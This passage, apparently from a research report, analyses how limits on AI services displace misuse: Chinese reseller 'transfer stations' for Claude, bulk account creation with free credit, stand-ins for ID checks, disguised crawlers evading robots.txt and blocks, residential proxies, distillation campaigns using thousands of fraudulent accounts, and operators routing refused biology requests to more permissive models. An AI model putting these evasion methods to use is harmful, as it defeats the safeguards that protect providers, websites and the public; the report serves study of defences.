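Rules for phone companies can also move the trade from one country to another. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards to receive codes in bulk. The Cambridge team suggests using the index to track the law's effect on prices.

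### China's transfer stations

Someone in a country where a company does not offer its AI model needs more than a phone code to use it. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but Chinese developers buy access through reseller proxies, which they call transfer stations. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), by a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes this trade operating openly on Taobao, Telegram and GitHub, with public lists that rank the stations by price and reliability.

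Anthropic has added checks in stages. New accounts need a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. On 5 September 2025 Anthropic also barred any business more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the business operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this thoroughly. Only certain uses or warning signs trigger the check, and Qian reports still being able to use Claude in mainland China without one.

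Some suppliers register or buy accounts in bulk, and others sell the phone codes, payment cards or technical knowledge needed to keep accounts working. A transfer station combines these accounts, takes payment in yuan and passes its customers' requests to Anthropic. Its customers include individual developers, companies that build the model into their own products, and smaller resellers who repackage the access on Taobao. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic closes one operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers are still available to the next operator.

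Stations usually charge 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for text that costs $1 at Anthropic's official price. Qian found discounts of 70–90% across the market.

Not all of Qian's account rests on equally firm evidence:

| What Qian reports | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Stations trade openly at 70–90% below official prices | Public listings and advertisements |
| Operators profit from cheap accounts, swapped models and users' data | Public discussions among developers |
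| Customers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists | Informal conversations |
| Agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for others | Informal conversations and desk research |
| Operators systematically sell records of users' conversations | Developers' assertions, which Qian calls unverified |
| Some accounts run on stolen payment cards | Qian says their share is hard to verify |

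The weakest rows matter most for judging identity checks. If recruiting stand-ins is common and cheap, a photo ID requirement only adds one more cost, but if it is rare, the requirement may be shutting out many buyers. Qian cites the precedent of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that registered people by scanning their eyes, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Those sales show that a market in borrowed identities can form, but the price was not for passing Claude's check.

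Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* says the investigation suggests that each new control has created a market for evasion "rather than reducing overall unauthorized access". The evidence does not show that the controls failed to reduce access, because Qian did not count users before and after each control or follow prices over time. Many people may have tried Claude once, run into the card check and settled for a Chinese model.

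Most of these customers also do no obvious harm. They are misusers in the broad sense because they break Anthropic's rules, but a student who uses Claude to debug homework is not a fraudster. Qian worries that a terrorist could use the same route. That person would probably be hard to notice among so many ordinary customers.

### Why evasion costs less than honest access

Resellers can offer access at an 86% discount because somebody else is paying for part of it. Otherwise, access through a reseller should cost at least a little more than the official price, even if the limits are ineffective, because getting round them takes work.

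The AI company often bears the cost of getting round its own limits. Qian reports that operators register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit that Anthropic gives new API customers. If an account costs 50 cents to create, each dollar's worth of use costs the operator 10 cents. Others resell unused allowances or exploit educational and corporate discounts. Some split a $200 monthly subscription among several people, because a subscriber who uses the full allowance gets far more text than $200 would buy through the API.

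With stolen payment cards, as with the stolen accounts in the theory section, the victim pays.

Customers may also give up their data, since every question and answer passes through the operator's server. Records of a strong model solving real programming problems are useful for training other models, and several developers told Qian that resale merely brings in customers and the profit comes from these records. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate online, but this does not show that transfer stations produced them.

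Price alone therefore understates the effect of limits. Suppose a $200 subscription provides $2,000 worth of use, so it costs a reseller 10 cents per dollar of use, the same as accounts with $5 of free credit. Now suppose every new account must pass an identity check, and paying someone to pass it costs $30. Resellers would stop using the free accounts, because nobody would pay $30 for $5 of credit. A shared subscription would cost $230 in its first month, or 11.5 cents per dollar of use. The check would close one of the two sources, but customers would hardly notice a change in price.

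Halving the subscription's usage limit would double the reseller's cost, here to 20 cents on the dollar, by the formula in the theory section. It would not affect accounts that use free credit or stolen cards, so resellers would have a reason to rely more on those. Some of the burden would then move from Anthropic to the owners of the cards.

Competition from other models also holds the price down. Chinese developers can use capable open-weight models at home for very little, so a transfer station that charged the full American price would probably lose most of its customers. Low reseller prices may therefore be due to good substitutes as much as to weak checks. Separating the two effects would require regular price records from before and after September 2025 and April 2026, like those Cambridge keeps for phone codes.

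### What the buyer gets

A low price is also worth less to the buyer if the product is worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined services that claim to resell well-known models. They found 17 by searching the code behind research papers, and 187 papers had used at least one. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

The researchers tested three of the reseller services in depth between September and December 2025. They sent the same questions to eight models through each service, and to the official versions for comparison. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the three services. The exam is multiple choice, so a model would get some answers right by guessing.

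They also tried to identify which model was really answering by comparing its responses to a set of test questions with those of known models. In trials where they knew which model was answering, this method was correct 96% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed. Two of the services sold GPT-5 but returned answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

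Qian cites the fall to 37% as evidence of swapped models, but in this case the answers at all three services matched Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money, though they could not confirm this from outside. That would leave the buyer with much the same result as a swapped model.

The services did better on difficult science and mathematics questions. One scored only 2.64 percentage points below the official models on average, while the other two fell short by 6.46 and 9.81 points. The researchers found no relation between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest one. One service charged about seven times the official price for a Gemini model.

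Zhang and colleagues looked at services popular with researchers, not the transfer stations that Qian describes. They tested no Claude models and found several prices at or above the official rate. The audit shows what resellers can get away with, but the proportion of cheap Claude sellers who do the same could be higher or lower.

Even a severe loss of quality may not cancel a discount of 86%. If a reseller charged 14 cents on the dollar and its model did as badly as Gemini-2.5-flash did on the medical exam, each correct answer would cost about 32% as much as one bought at the official price. But the buyer would not know which answers were correct. This is a serious problem for someone writing software or checking a diagnosis, but much less of one for a spammer, who can see at a glance whether a message reads well and discard the bad ones.

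People who want harmful answers may also get a worse product from resellers. When the researchers used known tricks to make Gemini-2.5-flash comply with harmful requests, the official version's answers scored as high as 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with about 0.67 through the resellers. With GPT-5-mini, one reseller resisted one of the tricks slightly less well than the official version, though both scores were close to zero.

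Customers also give up privacy, because the operator can read everything they send. Qian reports warnings among Chinese developers about fraud and blackmail. A company takes a large risk when it sends its source code through a stranger's server, as does a criminal, though the criminal gains anonymity in return. Four of the 17 services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing, leaving their customers to find another.

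These hidden drawbacks do add friction, but the friction is poorly targeted. It is greatest for people who need accurate answers or have trade secrets to protect, and least for those who send bulk messages.

### Small resellers and moving accounts

The English-language trade seems to be much smaller than the Chinese one. Okta, a company that sells sign-up and login software, looked at advertisements on criminal forums and messaging services in July 2026 and found more than half a dozen sellers. It examined two in detail, Poison Claude and Ecomagent, whose misconfigured websites revealed that each had fewer than 1,000 customers. Poison Claude had 881, of whom 872 were listed as active.

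Poison Claude charged 5–15% of the official price. Its website explained that it did this by collecting accounts with free credit on Amazon's cloud service, which offered new customers $100. Ecomagent claimed to rely on credits for start-ups. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 and Anthropic offers them between $25,000 and $100,000, so one successful application could supply a small reseller for a long time. An AI company could probably hurt both sellers more by tightening its free offers than by lowering every customer's limit.

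Buyers also risked paying for nothing. Okta followed one seller who asked $40 for an account on an AI video service and falsely claimed that the free trial would turn into a paid membership. A large criminal forum had already banned the seller for cheating customers. The video service had recorded more than 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts from only 251 internet addresses.

Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a user's device. It has not yet seen a passkey used in the sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be because passkeys are hard to produce in bulk, but fraudsters also have little reason to try while so many services accept a password. Okta sells software that supports passkeys, so it stands to gain if companies adopt them.

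Closing accounts may do little to disrupt the better-organised resellers. Okta describes services that connect to models from several companies at once, so they are less disrupted when one company shuts their accounts. The reseller sets up the connections once, and its customers can then change provider without opening a new account or rewriting their programs. In the theory section's example, a move that took $200 worth of time and set-up paid for itself after 50,000 requests. If 500 customers share that cost through a reseller, each needs 100 requests to recover its share.

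## What website measurements show about scraping

So far the AI company has mostly set the limits. Sites on the open web often limit the company, because its programs copy their pages.

Scraping means copying web pages in bulk with a program. Search engines depend on crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page. AI companies use crawlers to collect text for training models, to build an index that a chatbot can search, and to fetch a page when a user asks about it. OpenAI lists a separate program for each purpose, called GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. ChatGPT-User is the closest to an AI agent because it acts on a user's request.

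Much scraping is lawful, and site owners welcome some of it. A shop, for example, wants search engines to copy its pages because they send it customers. Scraping becomes misuse when it breaks a site's published rules, and the harm is more obvious when the traffic takes the site offline.

Many website owners object to scraping by AI companies because they get few visitors in return. In mid-2025 Google's search crawler took about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a website, while OpenAI's crawler took 1,700 and Anthropic's took 73,000. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites these figures from Cloudflare, which carries more than 16% of global internet traffic and sells tools for blocking crawlers. Part of the gap exists because crawlers that gather training text aren't meant to send visitors to websites.

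### Asking crawlers to stay away

The mildest defence is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists which programs may visit and which pages they may read. It dates from 1994 and became a formal standard in 2022, but programs can ignore it. It also relies on each program identifying itself accurately in the "user agent", a line of text sent with each request, which a programmer can set to anything. About 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million, according to *When Search Eats the Web* (2026).

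Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how well robots.txt works, using logs from 36 websites at their university, Duke. On one site with heavy bot traffic, they changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first version was the usual permissive one, and the second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third allowed bots into only one section of the site, and the fourth banned them from every page. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

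The table gives compliance scores for some well-known bots. For the delay rule, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two rules, it is the share of requests that went to permitted pages. The robots.txt file is always permitted, so a bot that reads the ban there and requests nothing else scores 100%.

| Bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
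|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome (anyone) | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots, on average | 62% | 31% | 26% |

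Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter, and the averages support this. But many bots were already leaving 30 seconds between pages before the file requested this delay. In the researchers' significance tests, only six of 27 bots kept to the delay more often after the request, while 12 changed their behaviour under the full ban. So the delay, the rule most like a rate limit, seems to have had less effect than the ban.

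The site received almost as many visits under the full ban (113,060) as under the permissive robots.txt file (113,601). Those totals include people and the exempt search engines, but also bots that never requested the file, which was true of 15 of 47 bots during the ban.

Some of the disobedience may come from impostors who use a trusted bot's name. Kim and colleagues checked which network each request came from and flagged as suspicious 33 of the 9,103 requests under Googlebot's name and 381 of the 15,132 under the name of Baidu's crawler. That is too few to explain the low scores, although Duke's filters had probably blocked some impostors before their requests reached the logs.

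Other studies have found better compliance by the big AI companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one that found major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. Kim and colleagues describe another, in which seven AI bots visited a test site. Six obeyed the file, as their operators had promised, but ByteDance had made no such promise and its bot did not obey. The Duke results mostly fit this, with Apple's crawler as a large exception. The worst scores were for tools such as Headless Chrome, a browser that runs without a screen and that scrapers often use without identifying themselves. Robots.txt therefore keeps out companies that can be publicly identified and embarrassed but does little to stop other scrapers.

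The Duke experiment also had no comparison site. The researchers had logs from 35 other websites for the period when one site was turning bots away, so they could have checked whether those bots copied more from the others, but they do not report doing so.

### Limits, blocks and an argument about Perplexity

A site can also enforce a rate limit for each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The server can tell a visitor that exceeds the limit how long to wait. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), which tested AI search agents on specially built sites, found that they differ in whether they obey these delays and whether they request robots.txt at all.

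Site owners can also leave the job to an infrastructure company. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explains that Cloudflare, for example, scores how likely a request is to be automated using known bot fingerprints, small tests that run in the visitor's browser and machine-learning models. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. Because it sees the same crawler at many websites, it could use its logs to check whether a crawler that one site turns away takes more from another, but it does not seem to have published such a comparison.

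In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages, of dodging blocks set by Cloudflare's customers (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, 2025). To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and got detailed answers. Cloudflare attributed them to a program that posed as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and changed IP addresses and networks when it was blocked. Cloudflare estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of websites, on top of the 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler.

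Perplexity said Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, an outside company that runs web browsers for AI agents, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. PC Gamer reported Perplexity's claim that it sent BrowserBase fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Perplexity also argued that an assistant is not crawling when it reads a page to answer a user's question, and that a company that cannot tell an assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which traffic is legitimate.

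If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's estimate was more than 60 times too high. But a counting error would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on unindexed sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity's other argument addresses this only by saying that the ban should not apply to such visits. Cloudflare sells the blocking tools, so it had an interest in the story, but its test is simple enough for others to repeat.

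When Cloudflare also blocked the disguised program, Perplexity answered from other websites, and its answers were vaguer. In the theory section's terms, those websites were a substitute with a relative quality below one. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped, and Cloudflare saw no other crawler replace it. The test covered only a few sites and two companies, but these results are among the few direct observations of what an AI service does immediately after a website refuses it access.

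### Puzzles, payment and signatures

Some website operators require visitors' computers to solve a puzzle. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) tested one such tool, Anubis, and found that it stopped simple scripts that fetch pages without running a browser. This was probably partly because the scripts identified themselves as scripts, which Anubis checks for first. A scraper that runs a full browser can solve the puzzle using its own processor time or, as Laurie and Clayton warned about email, somebody else's computer.

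Sites can also charge crawlers for each page or for access to the whole site. Large publishers already sell access through private licences. The Wall Street Journal, The Times and Le Monde, among others, admit OpenAI's crawlers in robots.txt but refuse those of other AI companies, a pattern that *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) links to licensing deals. Small sites have no lawyers to negotiate such deals, and *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a standard way for any site to set its conditions and price. Charging only works if a site's other defences can stop crawlers from taking pages for free.

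Cryptographic signatures can help websites detect scrapers that pose as known bots. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, a bot signs each request, and the site checks the signature against a key that the bot's operator has published. A scraper can copy Googlebot's name but not its signature. ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests, and Cloudflare lets websites apply different rules to agents that do. This should help honest agents get in, but an operator can still send unsigned requests from a program that looks like a person's browser. Signatures would stop those requests only if the site refused everyone without one, including nearly all its human readers.

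### Home connections for rent

Limits per address rely on each visitor having only a few addresses. If a site allows each address 60 requests an hour, a machine with one address can copy 1,440 pages a day, and copying a million pages in a day takes 695 addresses. Cloud companies rent out plenty of them, but the ranges are well known and many sites block them outright.

Residential proxies get round this by routing traffic through other people's home internet connections, so each request seems to the website to come from a different household. Operators get these connections by paying app developers to include their software, by paying people for "unused bandwidth", or by infecting cheap devices such as television boxes with malware. Santos, in *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, tracked 30 of these services for the security company Bitsight from January to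 March 2026 and saw 53 million addresses. At least 15% belonged to connections with an active malware infection.

Access typically costs around $3 a gigabyte. The known bots in the Duke logs copied about 53 kilobytes per visit, so a million such visits would cost about $160. Many services also switch to a new address after one or two uses, so scrapers never reach a per-address limit. Like a per-account cap, the limit only adds a cost to scraping, and that cost is very low.

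Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxies, told iTnews (*AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*) that AI "definitely seems to be driving demand" for proxies. Sites that block data-centre addresses may therefore have pushed some scraping onto the devices of people who don't know they are taking part. In Guerette's terms that would be malign displacement, although nobody has measured how much of this traffic is scraping that would once have come from a data centre. Cloudflare told iTnews that it can recognise bots by many signals other than the address, so proxies work best against sites with simpler defences.

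### What happened after the IPIDEA takedown

In late January 2026, Google removed web domains belonging to IPIDEA, one of the world's largest residential proxy networks, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). More than 550 hacking and espionage groups had used IPIDEA's addresses in a single week that month.

Before Google's disruption of IPIDEA, the network operator Lumen counted an average of 8.5 million devices a day in contact with IPIDEA's control servers. Days afterward it counted about 5 million, roughly 40% fewer, according to CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. Lumen later reported that IPIDEA was running again within hours, but with about a third less traffic and a quarter fewer devices for months. It passed its old size in early July, at close to 10 million devices a day. Even if traffic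 stayed a third lower for the whole five months, the loss would be about 14% of a year's traffic, which is more than the 3.5% to 6% of a year's attacks that the booter seizures prevented at best.

Santos found a much faster recovery. Google had taken down the websites where customers topped up their accounts, so Bitsight's accounts ran out of credit and it could not measure IPIDEA for 24 days. When it regained access on about 25 February, it counted 2.24 million addresses on the first day, which was back to the earlier level. Both measurements may be right, because Santos counted addresses that customers could rent through five IPIDEA brands, while Lumen counted the devices behind the network. An operator can restore the number of addresses without recovering devices by renting from rivals, which Google (2026) says proxy operators do when they lose their own devices.

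Lumen found that one of IPIDEA's large rivals, Popa, lost about 15% of its devices when IPIDEA went down and never fully recovered. Another, Jaguar, shrank from February to May, while a third, Kookeey, lost no devices. If IPIDEA's business had simply moved, its rivals should have grown. The losses look like diffusion of benefits, but deterrence probably had little to do with them. Jaguar seems to have lost devices because the action against IPIDEA also disrupted the malware that supplied them. Device counts also do not measure how much customer traffic each network carried.

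The clearest measurement comes from the action that the FBI, Google and others took on 2 July 2026 against NetNut, the company behind Popa, whose network went offline over about 60 hours. For *Measuring the NetNut takedown*, Layer3 Intel searched other proxy networks over the next fortnight for the 33 million IP addresses that NetNut had used in its last 30 days, and found 51% of them. Home IP addresses change all the time, so Layer3 Intel ran the same calculation from 4 June, before the takedown, to estimate how many would normally turn up elsewhere. It expected 17.96 million and found 16.90 million, which means that the takedown removed about 1.06 million addresses, or 3% of the total.

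Many of the remaining addresses had never belonged to NetNut alone. IPInfo told iTnews that 46% of the residential proxy addresses it sees are in several providers' pools, because one device can run several companies' software. When one provider closes, the others can still rent out the device. Bright Data, the biggest provider, could reach 28% of NetNut's addresses and was advertising itself as a "NetNut Alternative". NetNut's customers still had to find a new supplier, and Layer3 Intel measured the supply of addresses, not what those customers did.

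Layer3 Intel also noticed a less drastic measure. In the weeks before its July report, Google's search engine had begun to show a CAPTCHA to visitors from known proxy addresses whose browsers had no history. SerpApi sells search results that it scrapes from Google. By its own figures, 99.6% of its requests succeeded over the 30 days to 18 July, but its hourly average response time, which used to be near two seconds, repeatedly jumped to between 10 and 30. Layer3 Intel infers that the CAPTCHAs caused the delays. If so, they slowed a professional scraper but did not stop it.

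### What blocking costs everyone else

Blocking AI crawlers can hurt the site that blocks them. About 75% of the news publishers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, starting in mid-2023. Because they started at different times, the study could compare traffic changes at publishers that had blocked with changes over the same months at those that had not. *When Search Eats the Web* summarises the research on this question as showing that large publishers lose traffic when they block. However, publishers choose when to block, and if one blocks because it is already losing readers, the block could appear to have caused the loss.

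Defenses against scraping also inconvenience human readers. A puzzle that needs JavaScript blocks people who have turned it off as well as scraping scripts. When someone's television box is secretly working as a proxy, websites may treat the whole household's traffic as suspicious. Some of these households presumably see Google's search CAPTCHAs and have no way of knowing why.

Useful agents are the hardest group to exempt from blocking, because an agent that compares train times for a blind user may send the same kind of request as one that copies the whole timetable for resale. Montti, writing for Search Engine Journal, found Perplexity's case on this point strong. Signed identity could help if sites use it to admit agents rather than to block them more easily. Opt-outs also affect AI users. According to *When Search Eats the Web*, they have worsened AI search engines' answers in specialised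 fields where major publishers opted out, but have not harmed the engines' general knowledge.

### Copies that never reach the log

A server log lists every request a site received, so it measures load well. If a block halves the requests, the site's bills and slowdowns should shrink too. But the log doesn't show whether the site's text still ends up in AI systems, which some owners want to prevent.

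Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, traced chatbots' information back to the crawlers that collected it. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting program its own version of the facts. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later they asked chatbots about Alice. If a chatbot said New York, its information had come through the first crawler.

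Eighteen chatbots repeated facts from the sites. Ten of them gave details that the researchers had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and in many cases the chatbot's maker had no connection with the search engine. Six repeated facts served to what looked like an ordinary browser. Chatbots may therefore still get content from a site that bans every AI crawler by name but allows Google's, and the site's log will show only ordinary search engine crawling.

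The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and banned all bots from the other ten. For the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups. Only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped for both groups. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE, may have changed its source. While the sites were up, it gave facts from a version served to a Chrome browser. Once they were down, it also gave facts from the version served to Baidu's search crawler, though the researchers may have missed that version the first time.

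These bans came after the crawlers had already copied the pages, so the experiment shows that a late ban achieves little, but not whether an early one works. An owner could easily mistake the empty log of an offline site for success. Logs also undercount use while a site is up. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that AI services share a fetched page across their customers' accounts, so one logged request may have served thousands of people.

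Seiden and colleagues' method could measure displacement directly. A researcher could put the same facts on a protected site and an unprotected one, with different markers in each, and see whether chatbots that lost access to the protected site began to quote the unprotected one. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

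## What AI companies' incident reports show

AI companies have trouble seeing where users go after their accounts are closed, much as a website's log cannot show where a blocked crawler went next. The companies describe some of these account closures in threat reports. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that writes its reports, investigators start from the company's own detection tools or from a tip. They examine what the users were doing, try to identify them, ban the accounts and then improve the safeguards.

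The companies choose which cases to publish. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, the company warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and says it picked the most notable and novel ones. It does not estimate how much misuse it missed, and it cannot count what banned users did on other services. People who hit a limit and gave up left nothing to investigate, so the reports mostly describe determined operators and include almost nobody whom friction deterred.

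### Sixteen million exchanges

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic treats covert distillation by a competitor as misuse.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies used reseller proxies, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one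 replaced it.

The average comes to about 670 exchanges per account. Under the token bucket described at the start, a single account could send that many in ten minutes, while a person who asks Claude 25 questions a day would take four weeks. If Anthropic had allowed each account only half as many, the labs would have needed 24,000 more accounts. At 50 cents per phone code, those would have cost the three companies a combined $12,000. The same limit would have cut off the person asking 25 questions a day after two weeks.

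An average can hide some very busy accounts. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so each must have handled more than 3,400 exchanges on average. Later disclosures allow a comparison by day. The table draws on Anthropic's September report and, in its first row, on a letter the company sent to two American senators in June, as described in the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026).

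| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

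The cap of 2,000 requests a week in the theory section allows about 286 a day. Only Alibaba's accounts averaged more than that, and only at its peak. Under a cap of 100 a day, Zhipu would have needed nearly three times as many accounts, but Xiaomi and Moonshot would not have been affected. That cap would also have stopped a programmer whose agent sends several hundred requests in an afternoon. These averages understate the daily use of any account that Anthropic banned partway through, because it was active for fewer days.

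The labs continued despite bans and publicity. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the total it had reported for DeepSeek in February. It counted 23 million from Moonshot between May and July, about seven times the February figure. Alibaba, which the February report did not mention, made more than 151 million in the same three months. If that count is comparable with the one in the June letter, at least 122 million came after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Some of this growth may reflect better detection, because Anthropic had spent those months learning to connect accounts to companies.

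### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic is accusing competitors, and it cites the campaigns in support of American export controls on chips, which it already favoured. It says it identified the labs "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same users. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. The February report includes no reply from the three labs and no logs that an outsider could check. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, a reasonable question given how widely AI companies distil their own models.

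The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) have since backed the general claim in a joint September advisory on distillation, which accuses six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies do not seem to have checked every detail. They date DeepSeek's collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how common the practice is across China's AI industry.

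Some of the accused companies can also buy American models legally. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網. American export rules cover mainland China but not Singapore. OpenAI forbids direct use from China but serves some Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A lab that one provider blocks may therefore need only a contract with another.

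### After a ban or a refusal

The easiest place for misuse to move is another account at the same company. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. A single operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection while mass-producing fake political news. Each batch contained 15 headlines and three full stories, and Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is at least 100 batches, or more than three per account on average. The limits were evidently a nuisance, but 29 accounts were enough to get past them. Anthropic expected this person to come back, so it built detection around the way the operation worked to catch it on new accounts.

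Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. This is very direct evidence that safeguards can move misuse to other models. Anthropic presumably could see where Zhipu went because Zhipu used the older Claude model to grade the rival model's answers. Otherwise, Anthropic would have known only that the attempts on Fable had stopped.

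When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Nobody was blocking MiniMax at the time, but the speed suggests that an operation already set up to use the models can switch between them with very little effort.

In a May 2026 case, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to American models in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform's developers had already arranged for a competitor's model to answer questions that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and warned other AI labs and governments.

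The operator returned within days. Within weeks the developers were using new subscriptions under new identities, and they had changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions straight to more permissive models. Anthropic knows this because the developers used Claude to write much of the code. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups. The filter stopped Claude from answering the blocked requests, but Anthropic could not see the other models' answers, so there is no way to tell how much the block slowed the work.

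In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of request, so the researcher did all of the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that they provided mainly clerical help. Guerette would probably call this benign displacement. The evidence is better than usual because the models the researcher could not use and the ones used instead are all Anthropic's.

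Operators can also continue without the company that refused them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan for a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort employed at least hundreds of people, used thousands of fake accounts, and ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. OpenAI learned what happened after the refusal only because the user returned with the reports. An operation with so many staff could probably have written its plan without any AI model, so the refusal may have delayed it by an hour or two.

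Sometimes a company bans a user after the work is finished. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built a simulation toolkit that doesn't need Claude.

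### Several models at once

Using several models does not necessarily show that misuse moved from one to another. A China-based company that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude for conversations, another company's small model to suggest replies to its human staff, and a third model to edit pictures. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages as about 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them. The company seems to have picked each model for a different job. If one provider had cut it off, it would have needed a replacement for that job, and it was already using the other models.

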